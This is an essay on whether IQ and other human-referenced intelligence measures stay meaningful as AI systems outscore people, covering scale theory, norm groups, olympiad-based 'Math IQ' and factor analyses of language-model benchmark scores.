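# Whether human-centred measures of intelligence remain meaningful once machines surpass people

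## What the dispute is about, and what a measuring scale must supply

Human-centred measures of intelligence rely on people for at least one of the comparison sample, the tasks, the unit, and the marking of answers. Psychologists built IQ tests to compare one person with another. AI developers adopted the practice for models, and they report how many people a model outscores or how long its tasks would take a human professional. Machines now outperform people on a growing number of these tasks, and it is no longer clear which measures have a definite meaning.

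Public claims about AI rely on human-centred measures and on the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. In May 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a conference in Los Angeles that eventually "intelligence that is biological will be less than 1 per cent" of the total, as quoted by Euronews. *Musk: SpaceX, Starlink use "basically" no AI* (Axios, 2024) reported the same forecast as more than 99 per cent digital. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who head OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. News outlets also give AI models IQ scores. In July 2026 the Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported a score of 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and put it above 99 per cent of people, in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*.

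These claims depend on different assumptions about how intelligence can be measured. Musk's percentage makes sense only if someone could, in principle, add up all the intelligence in the world and divide it between people and machines. A limit relative to people requires a measurable distance between a person and a machine. An IQ requires only a ranking of people, although readers often mistake the number for an amount.

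As of December 2026, the best AI systems outperform nearly everyone at competition mathematics and have settled questions that no mathematician had. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school competition in the subject, AlphaProof finished one point short of a gold medal in 2024, and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored all 42 under the same official grading as the human contestants. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about one American pupil achieves a perfect score every two years. Also in 2026, AI disproved the general Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, which had been open since 1939. There is no human score to compare with a result like that.

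### Four ways in which a measure can be human-centred

A measure can be human-centred in four ways. It may rank scores against those of a sample of people, called a norm group. It may use tasks that people wrote or that people do for a living. Its unit may be human working time. The time horizon, for example, is the length of task, in hours of a person's work, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Or the measure may rely on human graders. An ordinary IQ test has a human norm group and human tasks, but it is marked with an answer key. Many AI measures drop one of the four features and keep others.

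The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis has no norm group. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, combines nine sets of tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, a weighted average of marks that does not place the model above or below any person. But the tasks are still largely jobs that people do. In one coding test, worth 15 per cent of the index, the standard is whether a software project's maintainer would merge the model's change, which is a human judgement.

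The Arena leaderboard depends mainly on its human graders, who vote on models' answers. Their votes produce Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on results against other rated players. On Arena, all the rated players are models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 and OpenAI at 1,481 as of March 2026.

Even when people write a test's questions, the performance of machines can determine which ones are used. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, a test at graduate level and beyond. The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, as the University of Sydney explains in *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025. The score was low partly because the organisers had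 removed questions that such models could answer, so it could not show how far the model stood below a person.

The measure OpenAI now favours relies least on people. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. It needs no norm group, human unit or graders, and depends on people only to the extent that they wrote the text. Yet OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, although an IQ score has no meaning without a norm group.

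The distinctions matter because the four human ingredients stop being useful at different points. Comparison with a norm group can show that a machine outscores everyone in the group, but it cannot measure further improvement. Tasks stop separating the best systems once all of them get full marks, whoever wrote the questions. Human working time is usable only while somebody can do the task, however slowly. Graders are harder to generalise about, because a voter who cannot follow either of two proofs cannot tell which is better, but a competent mathematician can often check a proof that she would never have found.

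### What each kind of scale allows

The conclusions a score supports also depend on the kind of scale used. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A scale's kind is determined by looking at the operations that produced the numbers and asking which other numbers would have recorded the same facts equally well. If a statement is true under one of these numberings but false under another, it reflects the choice of numbers rather than the thing measured.

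An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Squaring all the numbers turns these into 64, 81 and 100. The new numbers match the scratch tests just as well, but the two equal steps have become steps of 17 and 19. Any other strictly increasing function would also preserve the order. The scale therefore supports the claim that corundum is harder than topaz, but not the claim that diamond is as far above corundum as corundum is above topaz. The second claim is also false, because corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum (Brock, 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*).

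Averages have the same problem. Three minerals rated 5 have a mean of 5, while three rated 1, 1 and 10 have a mean of 4. Squaring every rating changes the means to 25 and 34, so the second group now has the higher mean. The order of the medians doesn't change.

An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Any conversion of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, is permitted. Converting to Fahrenheit, for example, turns 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius into 50, 68 and 86. The steps are still equal, at 18 each. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50.

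A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a constant (*y* = *ax*). Mass is measured on a ratio scale. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

A share of a total also requires amounts that can be added across separate things, as the masses of two objects can. A true zero does not guarantee this. Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, so 300 kelvins is twice 150, but mixing two cups of water at 300 kelvins does not produce water at 600. Musk's percentage therefore needs both a zero for intelligence and a rule for adding one mind's intelligence to another's.

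Suppose that nine people each score 100 on some test and a machine scores 900. The people together have half of the total. If the scale is only an interval scale, its zero is a convention, and adding 1,000 to every score records the same results equally well. The nine people now have 9,900 and the machine has 1,900, so the human share has risen to 84 per cent even though nobody's ability has changed.

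| Statement | What the scale must supply | Everyday parallel |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine is smarter than the person" | Order (ordinal scale) | Diamond scratches corundum |
| "The new model is smarter by as much again" | Equal steps (interval scale) | From 20 to 30 °C is the same rise as from 10 to 20 °C |
| "The machine is twice as smart" | Equal steps and a true zero (ratio scale) | Four kilograms is twice two kilograms |
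| "People hold one per cent of the total" | A ratio scale, and amounts that add across separate holders | One kilogram in a load of a hundred |

Most AI test scores, read as measures of ability, support only the first row. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that getting 6 questions out of 10 where someone else gets 4 does not make a person 50 per cent better at maths. The number of right answers is on a ratio scale, so six is one and a half times four, but it does not follow that ability differs by the same ratio. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes a similar complaint about charts. People plot scores over time and look for speed-ups, but the slope shows the pace of progress only if the scores have natural units, and most do not. Lizka advises checking the units first and,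 if there are no natural ones, treating the scores as loose orderings.

This would rule out much of the current talk about machine intelligence. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and has discussed the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". Brock objects that the phrase is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. His wider argument rests on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be ordered and added, so that a larger amount is made up of smaller ones, as is true of length but not of nationality. Whether a given attribute meets these conditions is a separate scientific question, and Michell accused psychologists of skipping it and going straight to building tests.

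Brock concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. That seems right about the evidence, but the assumption may still be true. The Mohs scratch test cannot show that corundum is twice as hard as topaz, which we know from other instruments, but that limit never showed that hardness has no amounts. Similarly, temperature scales had only conventional zeros until physicists worked out where absolute zero lay. *Representational measurement theory*, a chapter in *Stevens' Handbook of Experimental Psychology*, grants that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but rejects the inference that sound psychological measurement is impossible. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever makes the stronger claims. For example, anyone who says that one system is twice as intelligent as another has to explain what zero intelligence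 would be.

### A place in a crowd and an amount

A woman 180 centimetres tall may be the tallest person in her office and unremarkable in a basketball team. Her rank depends on the people she is compared with, while her height stays the same. An IQ score is this sort of rank, converted into points. As Brock puts it, the score "locates you in a crowd".

The LessWrong post on AI scores converts a machine's test results to an IQ based on how rare those results are among people. It takes the number of Americans a year who reach each level of the Mathematical Olympiad, works out how rare they are among the roughly 4.1 million people born in the same year, and finds the IQ that would be equally rare. A gold medal, which about five people a year win, converts to 171, and a perfect score of 42 points, which one person achieves every two years, converts to 177. If American schools improved until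 five pupils a year had perfect scores, a machine's 42 points would convert to 171 instead, even though the machine had not changed. The method also cannot give an IQ to a machine that does what no person can do, because there is no human rarity to convert. The post predicts that machines will reach that point soon, and suggests that it will be possible to compare them with each other for a while longer.

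Ranks are still useful. A raw score can look poor when the model beat most people, or impressive when most people would have done better, which is why *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* calls for more attention to how many people a model outperforms. That figure may well be more useful to an employer or a regulator, and it requires no unit of intelligence. But it can't distinguish between strong models once they all outperform everyone.

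A measure can refer to people and still have a proper unit. Hours of human work, for example, have a true zero, and four hours is twice two. But these hours measure how long a task would take a person, and treating them as an amount of something in the machine requires a further argument.

There are, then, four questions to put to any number that claims to measure intelligence:

1. What attribute does it measure? The psychologist Edwin Boring could offer only "what the tests test" in 1923, and when the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected definitions of intelligence they found some seventy.
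2. What is the unit, and is it the same size all along the scale?
3. Where is the zero, and does a score of zero mean that there is none of the attribute?
4. Whose performance fixes the unit and the zero? If it is people's, what becomes of the number when people improve, or when the task is one that no person can do?

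## What an IQ score says and where it runs out

### From mental age to rank

An IQ score has always depended on how other people perform, but psychologists have changed how the comparison works. In 1905 the French researchers Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test meant to identify schoolchildren who were falling behind. They sorted its tasks by the age at which children usually manage them, so each child's results gave a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. The result, multiplied by 100, was the original intelligence quotient. Under this formula, a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 9 ÷ 6 × 100, or 150.

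A year of mental age is not a fixed amount of ability, so mental age is not a true ratio scale, even though ages have a true zero and equal years. When Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised the test for American use in 1916, he credited a child with two months of mental age for each task passed at the lower levels and six months for each task at the highest. He aimed for an average score of 100 and went through three revisions before the median child of every age from 4 to 14 scored close to it.

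The quotient worked badly for adults, who go on ageing after their scores have stopped rising. The highest possible mental age on Terman's test was nineteen and a half, so a forty-year-old who answered every question correctly would have had an IQ of 49. To avoid this, Terman treated every adult as sixteen, which capped adult IQs at 122.

David Wechsler, an American psychologist, concluded that the Binet tests were too narrow and did not suit adults, according to his encyclopedia entry, *Wechsler, David*. He dropped mental age and compared each person with a group of peers instead. Modern tests follow him and use the formula

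IQ = 100 + 15*z*

where *z* is the distance between a person's score and the norm group's mean, counted in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If the norm group averages 50 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 62 correct answers has a *z* of 1.5 and an IQ of 122.5. The score of 136 that the press reported for GPT-5.6 corresponds to a *z* of 2.4, which about eight people in a thousand exceed.

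Publishers usually start from ranks. They find what share of the norm group scored lower than a given person, then look up the *z* that has the same share below it on a normal, or bell, curve. This method makes IQs follow a bell curve whatever the distribution of right answers. It also makes IQ an ordinal scale, because nothing in the procedure ensures that the step from 100 to 115 is the same difference in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

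### The norm group and its date

The norm group behind an IQ score is small. For the WAIS-5, the latest Wechsler test for adults, the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024). Each age band had 180 people up to age 69 and 100 after that, matched to the census by sex, ethnicity, education and region. Someone in their thirties is therefore ranked against 180 people. About one person in 180 scores above 138 and one in 741 scores above 145, so most age bands probably contain nobody above 145, and scores higher than that depend on extending the curve past the people in the sample.

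Tests also run out of questions. The ordinary Wechsler tables stop at a score of 160. In 2019 the publisher Pearson issued longer tables for its children's test after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children, as Raiford, Courville and colleagues explain in *Extended Norms* (2019). The longer tables can separate two children who both reached the old maximum with different numbers of correct answers, but not two who answered everything correctly.

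Norms also go out of date. For most of the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the one before. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In the United States the gain was about three IQ points a decade. Publishers now test a new norm group every 10 to 15 years and set its average to 100, so a person whose performance stays the same scores lower on a new edition.

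*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* examined special-education records from nine American school districts. Children who took one edition of an IQ test and later a newer one lost a substantial number of points, while those who took the same edition twice gained slightly. The newer edition's norms explain the loss better than any failure of schooling does.

The rate of the Flynn effect is changing. Winter and colleagues compared results for 186 people who took both the old and the new adult test, in either order and about four weeks apart on average, and found a difference of 1.2 points a decade. A comparison of the children's test with the new adult test in 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. In some countries the trend has reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found falling scores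 in seven European countries.

In American death-penalty cases, a few IQ points can affect whether a prisoner may be executed. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability, which clinicians diagnose from poor everyday functioning together with an IQ of around 70 or below. Professional guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the test's publisher collected the norms. Suppose a prisoner scored 73 in 2024 on the previous adult test, which has norms from 2008. The correction is 4.8 points, which lowers his score to about 68. At the newer rate of 1.2 points a decade, the correction would be 1.9 points and his score would be about 71, above 70 instead of below it. Neither score would settle the case alone, because clinicians also allow about five points either way for measurement error.

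IQ probably compares people reasonably well within a generation but badly across a century. A gain of three points a decade adds up to 30 points over a century, which would give the average American of the 1920s an IQ of about 70 on today's norms. Half the population was surely not on the edge of intellectual disability. One possible reason for the poor comparison is that the test does not measure the same attribute in groups a century apart, a problem called a lack of measurement invariance.

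### Where the ranks stop

Suppose somebody could test and rank all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. On a normal curve, the top rank would correspond to a *z* of 6.33, which is an IQ of 195 (100 + 15 × 6.33).

| IQ | *z* | Rarity | People alive at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
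| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 1 |
| 300 | 13.33 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | None |

An IQ above 195 matches no rank among living people, so ranking a machine that beats everyone can show only that its IQ is at least 195. Existing tests cannot establish even that, because every publisher's norm group is a tiny fraction of humanity.

### The "Math IQ" ladder

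The August 2026 post *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, whose method of converting rarity into IQ was mentioned earlier, makes the most careful recent attempt to give machines an IQ near this limit. Its "Math IQ" has four levels, all based on American pupils. The lowest is qualifying for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selection round for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

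| Rung | Americans a year | Rarity | Math IQ | First AI there, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME qualifier | About 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| IMO team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, one point short of gold (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | About 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| IMO perfect score | About 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

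The arithmetic is right, but some of the headcounts depend on the contest's rules. America has six team members because each country may send six. If the limit were twelve, making the team would convert to a Math IQ of 168 instead of 170. Medals also depend on how the other contestants score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, explains that the organisers award gold to roughly the top 8 per cent, so the cutoff was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A machine with 30 points would have won gold, and with it a Math IQ of 171, in 2024 but not in 2025.

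The gaps between rungs reflect how many pupils reach each one, which can be a poor guide to how hard the problems are. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Yet on the ladder a perfect score is only six points above a gold medal.

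The conversion also depends on who competes, because it treats every pupil who never entered as someone who would have failed. If ten times as many pupils could win gold given the interest and the coaching, a gold medal would convert to an IQ of 163. Seven of the 666 contestants in July 2026 had full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. That is one in 95, which converts to an IQ of 135 if the contestants themselves are the norm group. Among young Americans in general, the same 42 points convert to 177.

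Using the normal curve is harmless as long as 177 is just another way of writing "one in 8 million". It becomes a problem if someone takes the number to mean that a machine's ability is five standard deviations above average, because nobody has a norm group large enough to show how mathematical ability is distributed that far out. The logistic curve is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it agrees with the normal curve to within about a point at an IQ of 130, but at one in 8 million it gives 232 instead of 177.

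Perhaps the weakest assumption is that rarity measures ability. Hardly anyone can recite ten thousand digits of pi, mainly because hardly anyone wants to. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person, so the same method would have given it an "arithmetic IQ" above 195 half a century ago. We wouldn't conclude much about its other abilities from that score. We might for a person, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others (the g factor summarises this pattern), but a machine's abilities need not be related in this way.

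The ladder ends at a perfect score, and beyond that the post suggests letting the AI set the exam. An AI would count as superintelligent if it could write questions that no human expert can answer, even with existing tools, but whose answers are easy to check once revealed. One commenter objected that such questions are easy to make. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two secret 500-digit prime numbers and ask for the factors. The reply was that another AI should be able to solve the questions. That seems a sensible fix, though the test would then depend on which other AI is available.

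### Adding a trillion machines

Including machines in the norm group would compress the differences between people's scores. If a publisher renormed an IQ test on all 8.2 billion people and a trillion running copies of AI systems, and every copy outscored every person, people would make up the bottom 0.81 per cent of the group. The median person would be 0.41 per cent of the way up, which is a *z* of −2.65 and an IQ of 60. The highest-scoring person would have a *z* of −2.40 and an IQ of 64.

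| IQ among people | IQ among people and a trillion machines |
|---|---|
| 70 | 47 |
| 85 | 55 |
| 100 | 60 |
| 115 | 63 |
| 130 | 64 |
| 195 | 64 |

People keep the same rank relative to one another, but the gaps between their scores shrink unevenly. The 30 points between 70 and 100 shrink to 14, and the 30 points between 100 and 130 shrink to fewer than four. A change of unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, would have changed both gaps by the same proportion.

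People's abilities have not changed. They would answer the same questions as before, at the same speed and with the same mistakes. Their position in the group has changed, which may well matter to someone who competes with the machines for work. But this position depends on how many copies of the machines happen to be running. If the operators switched off nine-tenths of them, the median person's IQ would rise from 60 to 73.

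The new norms would also be useless for the current purposes of IQ tests. Every human would score below 70, so psychologists could no longer use that threshold to find the people who need help. The norms would not be much good for tracking AI either, because the median machine would score 100 after each renorming, however capable it was.

Test publishers choose norm groups to suit a purpose. They compare seven-year-olds with other seven-year-olds, although adults would outscore nearly all of them, because a teacher wants to know how a child is doing for her age. In the same way, comparing people with other people still makes sense when machines outscore them.

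### Whether an IQ of 300 could mean anything

People sometimes describe a future superintelligence, or a genetically enhanced person, as having an IQ of 300. If IQ is a rank within the population, that score means one person in 10⁴⁰. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and the highest scorer among them would have an IQ of about 201. The old quotient of mental age to actual age does give the number a meaning for a young child: a six-year-old with an IQ of 300 performs like an average eighteen-year-old. But to keep that IQ at eighteen, the same person would need a mental age of 54, and average scores stop rising long before that age.

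Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, an essay on genetic engineering, considers a person with the favourable variant at each of 10,000 places in the genome. It argues that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived, but doubts that IQ scores mean anything at that level. The two claims are compatible, because we can rank this person above everyone else without having any reason to assign them an IQ of 300 rather than 1,000.

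A better defence of such numbers compares intelligence with the protein content of maize. Breeders can produce a plant with more protein than any earlier one. If the old plants averaged 10 per cent protein with a standard deviation of 1, a new plant with 23 per cent is 13 standard deviations above that average, which is a meaningful description even though it lies far outside the old range. Defenders of very high IQs point out that some parts of mental testing have real units too. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, digit span is the number of digits someone can repeat from memory, and vocabulary is a count of words. Among people, all three correlate with IQ to some extent, so an IQ of 300 could stand for a set of predictions about them.

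As a made-up example, suppose the average reaction time on some task is 400 milliseconds and falls by 20 milliseconds for every 15 points of IQ. Someone with an IQ of 300 should then take about 133 milliseconds, which anyone with a timer could check.

But psychologists have established such links only within the human range. Reaction times that fit a rule of 20 milliseconds less for every 15 IQ points would fit a rule of 5 per cent less for every 15 points almost as well, because the two rules differ by about 3 milliseconds at most between IQs of 70 and 130. At an IQ of 300, the first rule gives 133 milliseconds and the second gives 202. At 400, the first gives a reaction time of zero. Maize breeders do not have this problem because they can measure the protein in the new plant directly, and the standard deviations just restate that measurement. Psychologists have no such direct measurement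 of intelligence, and some doubt that there is any quantity to measure.

The defence could still work for an enhanced person. If her reaction time, digit span and vocabulary all matched what an IQ of 300 predicts, the number would summarise something real. It fails for machines, whose abilities don't rise together as people's tend to. Suppose that the average person can repeat five digits backwards and that every 15 points of IQ add half a digit. An ordinary phone can store a million digits and reverse them, so its IQ on this scale would be about 30 million, even though the program that reverses them can't solve any reasoning puzzles.

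Test designers have other ways to raise a test's ceiling. They can allow 30 seconds for a problem that takes a very able person half an hour, or count the wrong attempts a solver makes or the hints it needs. These methods could rank machines that outperform everyone, but the results would be in seconds, attempts or hints. Converting them into an IQ would require a norm group in which some people do better than the machine and others do worse.

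## Whether people and machines can share one scale of intelligence

An IQ score describes a person fairly well because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. People and machines could share such a scale only if their abilities followed the same pattern. Psychologists have ways of checking this, and researchers now apply some of them to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

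### Why one number works for people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Many later studies have confirmed this. Correlations between mental tests are typically about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

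Spearman put the pattern down to a single general ability, which he called g, and he invented factor analysis to extract it from the scores. The simplest version assumes that each score depends on g and on something peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

*r*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂

Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and at 0.45 with a picture puzzle, and arithmetic and the puzzle correlate at 0.40. For vocabulary, *a*₁² = *r*₁₂*r*₁₃ ÷ *r*₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 0.81, so its loading on g is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.5 for the puzzle. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that g accounts for: 81, 64 and 25 per cent, or about 57 per cent on average. In real human samples, g usually accounts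 for 40 to 50 per cent.

Results from three tests are little evidence that one factor is enough, because three loadings can almost always reproduce three correlations. With four tests, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the data can show that one factor is not enough. Researchers then add more factors, and many keep only those larger than the factors they would find in random numbers.

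Even a good fit doesn't prove that the brain contains one general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests would produce the same correlations. If two tests each draw on 60 small, independent mental processes and share 30 of them, their scores will correlate at 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, without any general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists other explanations, such as abilities helping one another to develop.

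These explanations all depend on people having the same kind of brain. Two people who attempt the same puzzle use much the same processes, and anything that makes those processes work better in one of them, such as good nutrition in childhood, will also help that person with many other puzzles. A pocket calculator shares none of these processes, so we can't infer anything about its other abilities from its skill at arithmetic.

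### What a common scale requires

A common scale requires measurement invariance, which IQ tests may lack over a century. Members of two groups with equal ability must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, treats this as a precondition for comparing groups. Unless someone has checked that it is met, we cannot interpret a machine's score as we would a person's.

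In a hypothetical test with two questions, one asks for the product of 4,837 and 6,219 without a calculator, and the other shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. A person gets only the photograph right and a machine gets only the multiplication right, so both score 1 out of 2. If the total measured the same ability in both, they would have equal chances on each question. But if the person succeeds with 95 per cent of such photographs and 20 per cent of such multiplications, and the machine's rates are the other way round, the test's author determines which of them scores higher by choosing the mix of questions. On a test with eight multiplications and two photographs, the machine can expect 8 right answers and the person 3.5. With eight photographs and two multiplications, the expected scores are reversed.

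In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University in Australia showed that a good total score on an IQ test may mean little. They wrote a program of about 960 lines that applied simple rules to common types of IQ question, such as number series. It scored close to the human average on several published tests but could do nothing else.

In 2024 *Nonhuman Intelligence*, an essay on machine IQs, tried to test measurement invariance directly. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the same 26 matrix puzzles (grids of shapes with one missing) fifty times, described in words, and compared the answers with those of a human sample. A single factor fitted the human answers well. But Claude's fifty runs all came from one model and were nearly identical, so they lacked the variation that factor analysis needs, and the essay could not carry out the test.

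Different groups of people found the same puzzles hard, but Claude's successes were essentially unrelated to theirs. Another 36 people answered the questions as a check on whether the wording explained this difference. Their pattern of right answers resembled the other people's and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. This is a small test of one old model, but it suggests that Claude was solving the puzzles differently from people.

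The same test score can mean different things even for the same person at different times. *Nonhuman Intelligence* cites a study of students who took a medical admissions test twice. Their first scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory, and predicted their later grades. Their second scores correlated less with intelligence and much more with memory, and no longer predicted grades. If a test's questions were in a language model's training data, the model's score may be more like the students' second scores.

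Researchers have found clear failures of invariance in personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work that gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. The usual reliability check, which tests whether a questionnaire's items are consistent with one another, still sometimes gave good results. Agreeing with everything is not a problem on ability tests, because they have right answers, but invariance still has to be tested separately from reliability.

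### Whether models have a g of their own

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2023 that machines do not even have an intelligence scale of their own. He worried that people expected AI to pass through recognisable levels and so give warning before it became dangerous. He reasoned that if AI had an IQ, somebody could measure it, yet experts could not agree whether the best systems were at the level of a dog or a junior programmer. Human g also lets us predict some abilities from others, whereas AI's abilities had arrived in an order that nobody expected. Machines mastered chess long before conversation, and models that wrote rhyming poems could not count the letter i in "inconspicuous". Alfour added that developers increasingly extend their models with tools and extra training, so an AI is less and less a single system that could have an IQ.

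The surprising order in which machines gained abilities is weak evidence against a g factor. A g factor is a correlation between abilities, and abilities can be strongly correlated even if nobody can predict which one will appear next. Critics also pointed out that many abilities improved together between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, as we would expect if they shared a common factor.

Factor studies support the critics. The first version of Ilić's study, in October 2023, found that one factor explained 85 per cent of the variance across 1,232 language models. Many of the models were slight variants of one another, which can exaggerate correlations. For the published version, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates and analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, still well above the human figure. They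 got similar results when they left more of the near-duplicates in, so removing them was probably not the main reason the figure fell from 85 per cent. But none of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests makes a general factor look stronger.

The 2026 studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' own reports, and Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used scores from a public leaderboard.

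| Study | Sample | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard, 19 tests | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 74.5% of shared variance |

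Shared variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test, so the percentages in the table are not all comparable.

One reply in Alfour's defence is that a common factor could arise simply because later models are generally larger and have more training data, which makes them better at almost everything. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 40 on coding and 50 on history, and another scores 50 and 40. Two models from 2025 score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at history, yet across all four models, coding and history scores correlate at 0.88.

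Something like this happens in the real data. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on Zhu's main factor, and size accounts for nearly half on Kearns's. But the factor remains after these influences are removed. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar adjustment lowered Zhu's figure from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the margin of error includes the possibility of no fall. In Kearns's data, controlling for size cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

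The remaining correlation could come from training data. As Krakauer notes, language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers aim at the same well-known tests. Adjusting for size or date does not remove these influences. The objection therefore weakens the analogy with a general mental ability, but it doesn't make the factor useless. If more computing power and data improve performance on nearly every test, a model's score on some tests helps to predict its score on others.

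The factor's strength depends on the period and the choice of scale. Krakauer found that the largest component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among those from the following six months. The drop may reflect specialisation, though each group had only seven models. When Kearns applied a transformation that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the percentage scale, the one dominant factor split into two large ones. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to other data, the first factor's share of the variance rose to 92 per cent. There is no reason to assume that the percentage of right answers is an interval scale of ability, so neither result is clearly correct.

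A single score also misses some real differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, but it cites an analysis that also found a second component, which marks models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors among 60 models on 44 tests, though it calls its use of factor analysis a mathematical analogy rather than a cognitive one. In Zhu's data, a single index predicted 77 per cent of the variance in tests left out of it, and three factors predicted 81 per cent, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods.

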